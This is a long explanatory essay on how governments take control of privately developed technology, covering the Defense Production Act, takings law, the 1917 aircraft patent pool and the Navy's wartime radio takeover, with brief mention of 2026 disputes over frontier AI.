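# How governments take control of privately developed technology, from the airplane to frontier AI

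## How governments buy technology and how they can take control of it

Commandeering is a government's use of legal or economic compulsion to gain control of a privately developed technology, with or without taking ownership of it. A navy commandeers radio stations when it takes them over in wartime, and a ministry commandeers a factory when it leaves the owners in place but orders the factory to serve the army first. Commandeering returned to the news in 2026, when the US government clashed with makers of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability when released.

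People who write about these episodes often see the same sequence. Inventors and companies develop something with private money while officials pay little attention. Then a war, or the fear of one, persuades officials that they need the technology or that a rival must not have it, and the government moves to control it. This is a hypothesis to test against the record of aircraft, radio, encryption and AI. Seizures are easier to remember than the many inventions that armies simply bought. To judge the cases, it helps to know how a government buys from willing sellers and what it can legally do when buying fails.

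### The ordinary route

An acquisition system is the set of rules and offices through which a government states a need, budgets for it, awards a contract and accepts the product. The biggest belongs to the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A Pentagon purchase has five steps.

A military purchase starts with a requirement, a written statement of what a service lacks. Officials check that the need is real and that no existing program already meets it. For large systems, this could take a year or two under the joint review process that the Pentagon began to dismantle in 2025.

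The next step is the budget. Planners start work on a fiscal year's spending roughly two years before it begins on October 1. The president sends a request to Congress the winter before, and Congress appropriates money in named lines, which officials can't freely move money between. Congress also tends to miss the deadline and pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level. Stopgaps hurt new projects most. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the resolution now in force, lists a ban on starting new defense programs or raising production rates among the standard provisions. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, for the first time in its history, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which also criticizes the "lagging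 pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies."

Once they have funding, contracting officers run a competition. They publish a solicitation, companies bid and evaluators score the bids. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has 100 days to decide. This stage can easily take a year for a complicated purchase. The contract then sets the price, the deliverables and the government's rights in data and software. The last step is delivery, which includes testing and formal acceptance. In 2025, the GAO estimated that the largest weapons programs took an average of almost 12 years to go from program start to a first usable capability.

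Software moves faster than that, but the budget calendar still delays it. Suppose an army command identifies a need in January 2027. The services have nearly finished their fiscal 2028 request by then, so the item goes into the plan for fiscal 2029. The money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, and a stopgap spending bill would push that into 2029. After a nine-month competition, the command signs a contract in the second half of 2029, about two and a half years after it identified the need.

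That's tolerable for a ship, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in the same period. The requirement would then describe a product that nobody sells any more, and testers who had approved one version would have to start again on the next. The company may also have enough commercial customers to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

Slow buying explains fairly well why the government so often adopts technology late, but not why it would then compel an owner instead of paying one. Officials can buy commercial software through existing contracts and budget lines. They also have faster options, such as other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules.

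### Forms of control

Between an ordinary purchase and outright ownership lie many intermediate powers. The table runs roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the state gains | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Whatever uses it can bargain for, up to an "all lawful uses" term, which allows anything the law permits whatever the maker's own usage policy | Ownership, and the right to walk away |
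| Information demands | Knowledge of capacity, plans or test results | The product, its price and its customers |
| Rated orders | First place in the queue | Ownership, the normal price, and other business once the order is filled |
| Export license requirement | A veto over sales abroad and over access by foreign nationals | The domestic market |
| Secrecy orders | Silence about an invention in a patent application | Title to the invention and a claim for compensation, but no patent while the order lasts |
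| Exclusion of a supplier, for example by a supply-chain risk designation | Systems free of the product, and leverage over its maker | The technology, and customers outside the ban |
| Use of a patent without permission | Freedom to make the invention or hire someone else to make it | The patent, payment, and the right to license others |
| Shareholding | A claim on profits, sometimes with votes or vetoes | Management and the remaining shares |
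| Requisition | Possession or use of the property | Normally compensation, and sometimes the property itself afterwards |
| Nationalization | The whole company or industry | At most, compensation |

The measures are ordered by how much of the owner's legal position they preserve, which can differ from how much they hurt the owner. Exclusion leaves a company's property untouched but can ruin a firm that depends on government work or sells to others who do. A patent holder whose invention the army uses without asking may still receive a respectable royalty. Exclusion also gives the government no technology, and its value for control lies mostly in the threat of it.

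Governments also combine these measures. A government that holds some of a company's shares, controls its exports and requires it to fill government orders first may direct much of what the company does without owning it outright. This growth of government control over companies that stay privately owned is usually called soft nationalization.

### The Defense Production Act

Several of these powers come from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the US Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The original law had seven titles and went much further than today's. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953. It let the power to requisition property lapse, along with powers over prices and wages, labor disputes and credit. The DPA has therefore not been a law for seizing companies since 1953, though some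 people still describe it that way.

**Title I** covers priorities and allocations. The president, or an agency acting for him, can place a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of unrated work. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. Rules that the Interior Department issued in December 2026 for energy orders generally give a supplier 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, with two days for certain emergencies, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Willful violation is a crime.

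The power has limits that matter for technology companies. Under the main regulations, which the Commerce Department runs, a supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it need not charge less. It may refuse the order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item. These rules are simple enough to apply to steel plate, but it is much less clear whether software without its maker's usual restrictions counts as the same item or as one the maker has never supplied. That question came to matter in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum, the subject of Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

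Allocation, the other half of Title I, is less routine than rated orders and lets the government control materials, services and facilities directly. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship in that market.

**Title III** lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production that defense needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. Companies take this money voluntarily, but Title III has recently become a way for the government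 to acquire part of a company. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department in line to become its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303 of the Act as the authority. That section lets the president "make provision" for various incentives but doesn't explicitly mention buying equity, and some members of Congress have asked for the legal basis.

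**Title VII** contains the Act's definitions and several separate powers. The president may obtain from any person the information needed to administer or enforce the Act. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is little for a large company, but a court can also enforce a subpoena. The government must usually keep the information confidential. Another section allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors plan production together at the government's invitation and gain a defense against antitrust claims. President Trump made such agreements possible for munitions in June 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the worst bottlenecks.

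The scope of the Defense Production Act depends on the definition of "national defense," which Congress has broadened to include energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Administrations have used the Act for missiles and to speed deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. The Act's defenders reply that markets alone won't maintain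 capacity that only a war would use. Both points can be right, but the refinery money at least is hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of the Act.

### The 2023 reporting order

The first large use of the DPA on AI developers relied on Title VII. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, the most capable general-purpose models. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make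 a system do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

The order only required companies to report information. A company with alarming test results had to hand them over, but it didn't have to pass any test or get permission before releasing the model. Critics, including many Republicans, objected that Congress had written the Act to get things produced, and that a standing duty to report on civilian research stretched it too far. Supporters could point to the Act's broad text, which lets the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate." No court settled the argument. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

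Revoking the order did not change the statute, so a later president could issue much the same order for as long as the information power is in force.

### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act's provisions expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, but the provisions still lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30 of that year.

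The stopgap funding law for fiscal 2027 extended the DPA again. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text prepared for the Senate in August, moves the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 on August 8, the House cleared it on September 1, and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Agencies have kept using the Act since then, for the refinery funding in October and the Interior Department's rule in December. As of early December 2026, the authorities are in force but will expire within days unless Congress acts again.

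A lapse in the Act would have less effect than it might seem. The law firm Haynes Boone advised about the 2025 gap that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under umbrella contracts they had already awarded. Four sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements, government review of foreign investments, and a liability shield for companies that break other commitments in order to obey the Act. The general information power does expire, so a reporting order like the 2023 one would lose its legal basis in a lapse.

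A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA for longer, until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate companion as of August. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the bill would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, bar the use of the Act to acquire stock if the government would end up with 15 percent or more of a company, and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would therefore narrow the government's power to give orders but strengthen its power to demand information. A new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, including AI.

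### What the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution ends with the words "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The government may therefore take private property, but it has to pay for it. Courts normally measure the payment by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would give a willing seller. The payment is meant to cover the owner's loss, so the owner of the only machine that could win a war can't charge the government for the value of winning it.

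Temporary control can count as a taking. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner could not serve its customers during that time. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the lost customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. Intangible property can be taken too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Court treated trade secrets as property that the government can take by disclosing or using them. That reasoning could apply to source code or model weights, though it would be hard to set a market price for a copied file that its owner still has.

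Many forms of control require no compensation. A rule that only makes property less profitable is usually not a taking, and courts consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The affected company's customers have an even weaker claim. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the year, and Omnia, another firm, lost a contract to buy some of it cheaply. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, and owed Omnia nothing. A customer whose order is delayed today because the supplier must fill a rated order first is in much the same position, and the DPA's liability shield may stop that customer from suing the supplier.

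Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code in effect lets the government use any US patent without a license and pay a price that a court sets later. The patent owner's only remedy is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation," so the owner can't get an injunction. The same protection covers a contractor that makes the invention for the government with its authorization or consent, which means the owner can't stop a rival from filling the order either. Congress created the right to sue in 1910 and extended the protection to contractors in 1918. The statute doesn't give the government access to anything the patent leaves out, so the government can't use it to make a company hand over unpublished code or teach anyone how a factory runs.

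### The steel seizure case

The leading case on who may order a taking is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union was about to strike over wages. President Truman feared that a stoppage would cut off weapons production. Hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies sued, and a district judge blocked the seizure at the end of the month.

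The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2 by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, one of them the DPA, whose requisition title was still in force. But the government conceded that it hadn't met those conditions, and it called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes, and had declined. Black thought the president's authority as commander in chief over a theater of war did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. He considered that a decision for Congress, because it was a matter of lawmaking.

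The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and later courts have relied most on Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. When Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had set out other procedures and Truman had followed none of them. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, stressed the emergency and the many earlier presidents who had seized property first and sought approval afterwards.

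*Youngstown* mainly restrains presidents who act without authority from Congress. Some of the authority Congress had granted survived the lapse of the DPA's requisition title in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the other statute that Black discussed, is still in the US Code. It lets the president place a compulsory order for goods the armed forces need and take possession of the plant if the owner refuses to fill the order.

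## Airplanes: the Wright brothers and the 1917 patent pool

In 1898, during the war with Spain, the US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an airplane that could carry a pilot. Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had already flown small unmanned machines. The money came through the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which paid for experiments with new weapons. Langley's team tried to launch the full-sized machine from a houseboat on the Potomac on October 7 and December 8, 1903, and it fell into the river both times. Newspapers and congressmen mocked the department for wasting the money. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in a machine they had paid for themselves.

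The Army paid for an airplane early, but it chose the wrong machine, and the embarrassment probably helps explain how it treated the next inventors who wrote to it.

### A reluctant customer

The Wrights made 105 flights in 1904, the longest about five minutes. In January 1905 they wrote to their congressman, offering to sell the War Department either finished machines or everything they knew, with a license to their patents. The letter went to the board that had paid Langley, which replied that it could not finance experiments and that a device must first reach "the stage of practical operation without expense to the United States." The Wrights had not asked for development money, and they had told the board they were already flying. Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a biography sympathetic to the brothers, reprints the correspondence.

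The Wrights tried again on October 9, 1905, proposing that the Army accept and pay for a machine only after it had flown at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour. The price would depend on its performance. The board sent back the same stock paragraph and asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings. When the brothers asked what performance the Army wanted, the board decided that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The Wrights' machine had flown 24 miles with Wilbur aboard earlier that month. The Army could not begin an ordinary purchase without a written requirement.

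The brothers' caution also made them hard to buy from. The British War Office wanted its attaché to watch a flight, but the Wrights would fly for him only once a sale was ready to close. Britain gave up in December 1906.

Washington changed course in 1907, after President Theodore Roosevelt passed a magazine clipping about the Wrights to his secretary of war. On December 23 the Army Signal Corps published Specification No. 486 (reprinted in full in Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, *The Wind and Beyond*, 2003). It called for a machine that could carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles, stay up for an hour and reach 40 miles an hour. The price would rise or fall by 10 percent for each mile an hour above or below 40, and the Army would reject anything slower than 36. Some journals thought these terms absurdly strict, but Signal Corps officers answered that they had based them on what inventors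 said they could do.

The Wrights enclosed a $2,500 check with their bid in January 1908. The rules required a deposit of 10 percent of the price for a 40-mile-an-hour machine, so they were asking $25,000. They won a contract, and Orville began the trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, that September. On September 17 he crashed, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The tests resumed in July 1909 with a new machine, which averaged 42.583 miles an hour and earned a 20 percent bonus. On August 2 the Army bought it for $30,000, including the training of two pilots. The purchase took 19 months from specification to sale.

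### The patent fight

The Wrights' patent, which they applied for in 1903 and received in 1906, covered a way of controlling an airplane from side to side. The pilot twisted the wings in opposite directions, so that one side lifted more than the other. Glenn Curtiss, an engine and airplane builder from New York State, got the same effect with ailerons, small movable surfaces that he argued were a different invention. The courts generally sided with the Wrights, who won before a judge in 1913 and on appeal in 1914. That year Curtiss refurbished Langley's failed machine for the Smithsonian and flew it, hoping to show that a workable airplane had existed before the Wrights'.

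The Wrights' victory in court had little effect on airplane manufacturing. Orville, whose brother Wilbur had died in 1912, filed a new suit against only Curtiss, who went on shipping airplanes, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an online history. In October 1915 Orville sold his company and its patents to New York investors, whose business soon became the Wright-Martin Aircraft Corporation. The same history puts the price of the patent at between $250,000 and $500,000, while NASA's *Model Research* (2024), an online copy of Alex Roland's 1985 history of the agency's predecessor, puts it at more than $1,000,000.

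The new owners wanted to recoup their investment, so on December 18, 1916, Wright-Martin wrote to the major manufacturers demanding 5 percent of the price of every airplane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Because of the minimum, a small firm that sold less than $200,000 worth of airplanes a year would have paid more than 5 percent, and one that sold $50,000 worth would have paid 20 percent. Curtiss was also asking for royalties on his own patents.

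American manufacturers were meanwhile producing few airplanes. The Army had ordered only 59 in the eight years before 1916. It ordered 366 in 1916 and received 64. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and a joint Army and Navy board asked for 3,000 airplanes. The manufacturers answered that their existing factories had ample capacity for that number, according to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *The 1919 Aircraft Year Book* (1919). Then French and British missions arrived in Washington, and the target rose to 20,000. The established airplane makers could not build that many alone, so officials turned to the car industry.

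### The 1917 settlement

In January 1917, before the United States declared war, the Navy and War departments asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body less than two years old, to find a way to resolve the patent dispute. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, signed the Navy's letter. The committee had no authority over the aviation industry, but Charles Walcott, who led its executive committee and had succeeded Langley at the Smithsonian, was good at persuading Congress.

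One member suggested asking Congress for compulsory licensing. On February 1 the committee decided to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. Before sending the recommendation, it met representatives of Wright-Martin, who were willing to sell. At that meeting someone also raised cross-licensing, in which companies open their patents to one another for a set fee, as American carmakers already did.

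Walcott then wrote to President Wilson asking for $1,000,000 to acquire basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise." Within little more than a month, Congress enacted the request as a rider on a naval spending bill. This gave Walcott some leverage because condemnation is compulsory purchase, so an owner who refused to deal could lose the patent and have to argue about its value afterwards.

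Once it had that power, the committee met the manufacturers on March 22 and proposed a pool. Each maker would pay $200 for every airplane it built. Wright-Martin would get $135 of this until its patent expired in May 1923, and Curtiss's company would get $40 until 1933 or until it had received as much as Wright-Martin. The other $25 would run the association that managed the pool. Two days later Walcott suggested that the government might prefer to buy out each company for $1,000,000.

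The war then raised the number of airplanes to be built from a few thousand to tens of thousands. A fee that had looked modest would now bring in a fortune, and the companies' talks over exact terms broke down. In June the committee resolved to cap the royalties to Wright-Martin and Curtiss at $2,000,000. By July 12 its patent subcommittee had an agreement that the manufacturers would accept. The agreement left out engines and provided for separate decisions on the value of later inventions. It also let the government give one company's design to another to build, if the second company paid a royalty of 1 percent of the airplane's price. The government thus gained both access to the old patents and a cheap way to spread new designs among its suppliers.

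The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, formed on July 24, 1917. Any reputable builder with government aircraft work could join, and members gave up their claims against each other for past infringement. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a historian's conference paper, reports that the pool soon held nearly 200 patents. One of its three trustees was W. Benton Crisp, a lawyer for Curtiss who had helped draft the agreement. Critics called the association an "aircraft trust" that favored large companies over small inventors. The Justice Department found it legal that October.

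In April 1918 the members signed a supplement that halved the patent holders' royalties for the rest of the war. The table shows the effect on a manufacturer that built 500 airplanes, assuming the association's own $25 stayed the same.

| Recipient | Original fee per airplane | 500 airplanes before the cut | 500 airplanes after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | $67,500 | $33,750 |
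| Curtiss | $40 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Association | $25 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Total | $200 | $100,000 | $56,250 |

If the manufacturer's airplanes sold for $10,000 each, Wright-Martin's original demand of 5 percent would have cost it $250,000, with Curtiss's royalties on top.

The secretary of the Navy thanked the committee for saving the $1,000,000 that Congress had set aside. But the government still paid the fees indirectly, because manufacturers included them in the price of the airplanes it bought. Members built 13,943 airplanes under the agreement by the end of 1918. If the fee applied to every one, the total was between $1.6 million and $2.8 million, probably nearer the lower figure because output was highest after the fee was cut.

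### Did patents block production?

In the usual account, lawsuits and royalty demands had brought the industry to a standstill just as the country needed airplanes, and the government got it moving again. A naval chronology on HistoryCentral describes the association's founding as the removal of "a large obstacle" to expanding production. NASA's history gives a similar account, in which litigation had frightened manufacturers out of the field, Curtiss's royalties were making prices prohibitive, and the Wright-Martin letter finally made the situation intolerable.

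Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject nearly all of this. A patent hold-up occurs when an owner uses the threat of a lawsuit to block production or extract an excessive fee. They argue that none took place, that officials invented the story to persuade Congress to authorize condemnation, and that the government then used the threat of condemnation to push royalties down. They say the government, which their subtitle says "commandeered" the patents, acted as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that it can dictate terms, and designed the pool to get technology from its suppliers almost free.

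*How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), a summary for a general audience published by Oxford University Press, traces the usual account of a patent hold-up to officials' letters that cited no evidence. It adds that the Wrights licensed their patent widely and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. The pool held the royalty on the Wright patent to about 1 percent, in a year when Congress treated 5 percent as fair for a patent owned by an enemy national. *The Patent Wars*, which summarizes the same research, adds that the military was paying an 18 percent patent fee on machine guns. Output, investment and patenting in aviation were all rising before 1917.

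Curtiss's sales are strong evidence for their view. He was the main target of the Wright lawsuits, yet his company was the country's most successful airplane maker. It reported sales of $6 million in 1915, the year after it lost in court, and had $11 million in orders by October 1916. The US Army was buying almost nothing in 1915, so most of that year's sales must have been to other customers, and Britain and France were ordering from American factories. The dates are also evidence against blaming Wright-Martin for the Army's shortage. The company sent its letter on December 18, 1916, when the year's deliveries were nearly over and the Army was already some 300 airplanes short.

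Smaller firms may still have been afraid. Matt Levy, a former patent lawyer for a technology trade association, searched old newspapers for a rebuttal, Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015). He found a *New York Times* report of the $10,000 minimum, published the day after the letter, whose subheading said many companies might have to close. The trade press called the terms "practically prohibitive" for most American builders. A newspaper had reported in 1914 that aviation had been "dormant" since the ruling for Orville. These reports show that the demand was real and that people in the business were alarmed, but they don't identify a factory that stopped work. The 1914 claim is also hard to reconcile with Curtiss's sales a year later.

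The carmakers' caution is the best evidence for the usual account. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association's yearbook describes them as wary of airplane contracts because of the unsettled suits. They also remembered the Selden patent, which had once claimed the automobile itself. The association had an obvious interest in describing a problem it had solved, but a carmaker with an Army order in 1917 did have reason to fear a lawsuit, because Congress did not extend the law on government use of patents to cover contractors until 1918. The carmakers' hesitation mattered much more than it would have a year earlier because the target was now 20,000 airplanes.

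The growth in airplane production after the settlement doesn't show whether the patent suits had held the industry back, though people often cite it. Quarterly output rose from 462 airplanes in mid-1917 to 4,194 at the end of 1918. On July 24, 1917, the day the association was formed, President Wilson signed a $640 million appropriation for Army aviation, as Aviation Week (1917) reported. With that much new money, the industry would have grown under almost any patent arrangement. Tom Crouch, a historian of the Wrights, accepts that the country had fallen far behind Europe by 1917 but finds "little solid evidence" that the patent suits had a serious effect, in a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015).

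Patents probably had not stopped American aviation, but they might have slowed the entry of new manufacturers in 1917. The government had a real problem to solve and used it to get a very good price. It never condemned a patent, and Wright-Martin could in principle have refused the pool and let a court set the value of its property. But Wright-Martin would then have been suing its most important customer at the start of the largest order in the industry's history. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the pool in June and promptly received multimillion-dollar contracts.

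Katznelson and Howells suspect that the low royalties also did lasting damage, since aviation patenting declined and aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade afterwards. This hypothesis needs more work, because the end of the war would have depressed sales anyway. The pool remained in place long after the war, until 1975, when the aerospace companies agreed to dissolve it to settle a Justice Department antitrust suit.

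## Radio: the Navy's takeover of 1917 to 1920

The government gained the use of aircraft patents by bargaining, backed by the possibility of condemnation, but it took over the country's radio stations without bargaining. President Wilson ordered the takeover on the day the United States entered the war, and the secretary of the Navy then spent more than two years trying to keep the stations permanently.

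### Before the war

Radio at that time mostly meant wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code between ships and the shore or across oceans, where it competed with undersea cables. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated it in the United States in 1899. That December his new American company told the Navy that it would lease equipment but not sell it. Marconi's standard lease barred customers from exchanging messages with stations that used another maker's sets. The Navy refused these terms, and in 1903 it fitted many of its major ships with German equipment, according to *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963). Howeth, a retired Navy captain, generally sees these disputes from the Navy's side.

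Several American inventors set up rival companies, which fought Marconi and one another over patents. By 1912 American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, was the only important radio operating company left in the United States.

The Navy had radio on all its surface ships by mid-1907, as Howeth's *Early Growth of Naval Communications* (1963) reports, but the fleet made little use of it. *Inventing American Broadcasting, 1899-1922* (Douglas, 1987) describes officers who left the sets to enlisted operators, who often sent private messages. In 1912 an officer, Stanford Hooper, arranged a test of radio signaling during fleet exercises. He listened all day and heard nothing, because every ship had used flags. The Navy made him its first fleet radio officer that August, and he put a young officer in charge of radio on each ship. A squall in Chesapeake Bay in 1913 helped his case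 by hiding the flags for half an hour. When it cleared, the ships were in exactly the formation the admiral had ordered by radio.

Congress passed the Radio Act in August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank. The act required stations to hold a federal license, and every license provided that "in time of war or public peril or disaster" the president could close the station, remove its equipment, or let any government department use it "upon just compensation to the owners." Anyone who took a license therefore accepted the risk of a takeover. The condition also gave Wilson the clear authority from Congress that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

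The Navy was running private stations well before the United States entered the war. In September 1914 it took control of an unlicensed German-built station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, to stop it from sending military messages. In 1915 the Commerce Department refused to license another German station, at Sayville on Long Island, because it said a more powerful transmitter had made it a new station. The Navy took over that station too and handled commercial traffic with Germany, which brought in almost $1 million in 1916, according to Aitken's *The Continuous Wave* (1985). The Navy also closed American Marconi's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, for nearly four months after it relayed a British cruiser's request for provisions and newspapers. The company sued, but the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction.

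### The takeover of April 1917

On April 6, 1917, Wilson issued Executive Order No. 2585, which directed the government to take over every station "required for naval communications" and allowed it to close the rest. He left enforcement to Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, who acted the next day.

Douglas and Aitken agree that the Navy closed 28 commercial stations, but they differ on how many it kept running. Douglas gives 53, while Aitken counts 67 private coastal stations in all, which would leave 39. Aitken lists the long-distance stations separately, which may explain part of the gap. But the Navy also bought 53 stations in 1918, so Douglas's figure may refer to that later purchase.

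Amateurs immediately lost the right to use radio. For the rest of the war, private citizens could not legally have even a working receiver, according to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*. One city manager announced that owning a wireless station was treason. The magazine of the American Radio Relay League, an amateur association, stopped publishing after its September 1917 issue, and many of its readers joined the Navy as operators. The government lifted the restrictions in 1919.

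The 1912 act promised owners just compensation but set no rate, and Wilson's order did not mention payment. The two main American owners, American Marconi and the Federal Telegraph Company of California, sold most of their stations to the Navy in 1918, so the sale price settled compensation for those stations. The German owners did worse. According to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918), the Navy had promised to return Tuckerton's equipment and earnings after the war, but it put the money from both German stations into Liberty Bonds over the protests of the owners' agent, who was by then in an internment camp.

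*Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy also directed the factories. The Navy needed more than 10,000 radio sets. Hooper, who now ran its Radio Division, dropped competitive bidding, assigned each item to the firms best equipped to make it and gave them two days to name a price. If a company seemed to be profiteering, the Navy paid it cost plus 10 percent. Hooper wanted two suppliers for everything, so he told any sole supplier of a part to show a competitor how to make it. Crocker-Wheeler, which made nearly all the motor-generators, did not want to give its blueprints to General Electric. It suggested a different company as the second supplier after being threatened with a government takeover.

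### Who would pay for the patents

The most valuable new device was the three-element vacuum tube, which could amplify a faint signal and also generate a steady radio wave. In September 1916 a court ruled that American Marconi and the inventor Lee de Forest were each making tubes that infringed a patent the other held. After that, neither could legally make the tube without the other's consent.

Military suppliers thought they were safe from such rulings. The 1910 law on government use of patents allowed owners to sue the United States. When American Marconi sued Emil Simon, a Navy supplier, in 1915, two courts held that suing the government was the patent owner's only remedy. Manufacturers began to build whatever the Navy designed, including equipment that infringed other companies' patents. On March 4, 1918, the Supreme Court reversed the Simon decision and made suppliers liable, and the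 suppliers threatened to stop production.

On March 29 Franklin D. Roosevelt, as acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to the De Forest company accepting responsibility for patent claims on the government's behalf. A few days later he told the Navy's purchasing bureau that other contractors would get similar letters if they needed them. Congress gave the promise a legal basis on July 1, when it passed the contractor protection that is now in section 1498. The aircraft makers had settled their patent dispute by paying one another fees, but in radio the government let contractors infringe and agreed to pay the patent claims itself.

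Douglas credits this truce with significant advances, because companies put less effort into lawsuits and more into research. Its effect may have been slightly narrower, since Western Electric was already building vacuum-tube sets for submarine chasers in March 1917, a year before Roosevelt's letter, according to the Navy Engineering Bureau's *Radio Telegraphy*. Roosevelt's indemnity kept existing production going after the Supreme Court had put it at risk.

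But the patents were a real obstacle, and the evidence for this is much better than it is for aircraft. Once the wartime protection ended, no company could lawfully sell a complete modern set. In January 1920 the Navy's engineering bureau wrote to General Electric and the telephone company AT&T that ships were at sea without the tubes they needed to hear one another properly, which put lives in danger.

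An interdepartmental board spent more than two years working out what the government owed. It examined 1,400 contracts for $40.4 million of equipment, and in May 1921 it recommended payments of $2,869,700, or about 7 percent of that amount. Seven claimants alone had asked for $14.9 million. American Marconi first listed 350 patents as infringed but cut its list to four, and the board recommended paying it $1.25 million. Congress declined to approve the awards because it thought such claims belonged in court. Howeth reports that nearly all the claims were eventually settled in the Court of Claims.

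### Buying the stations

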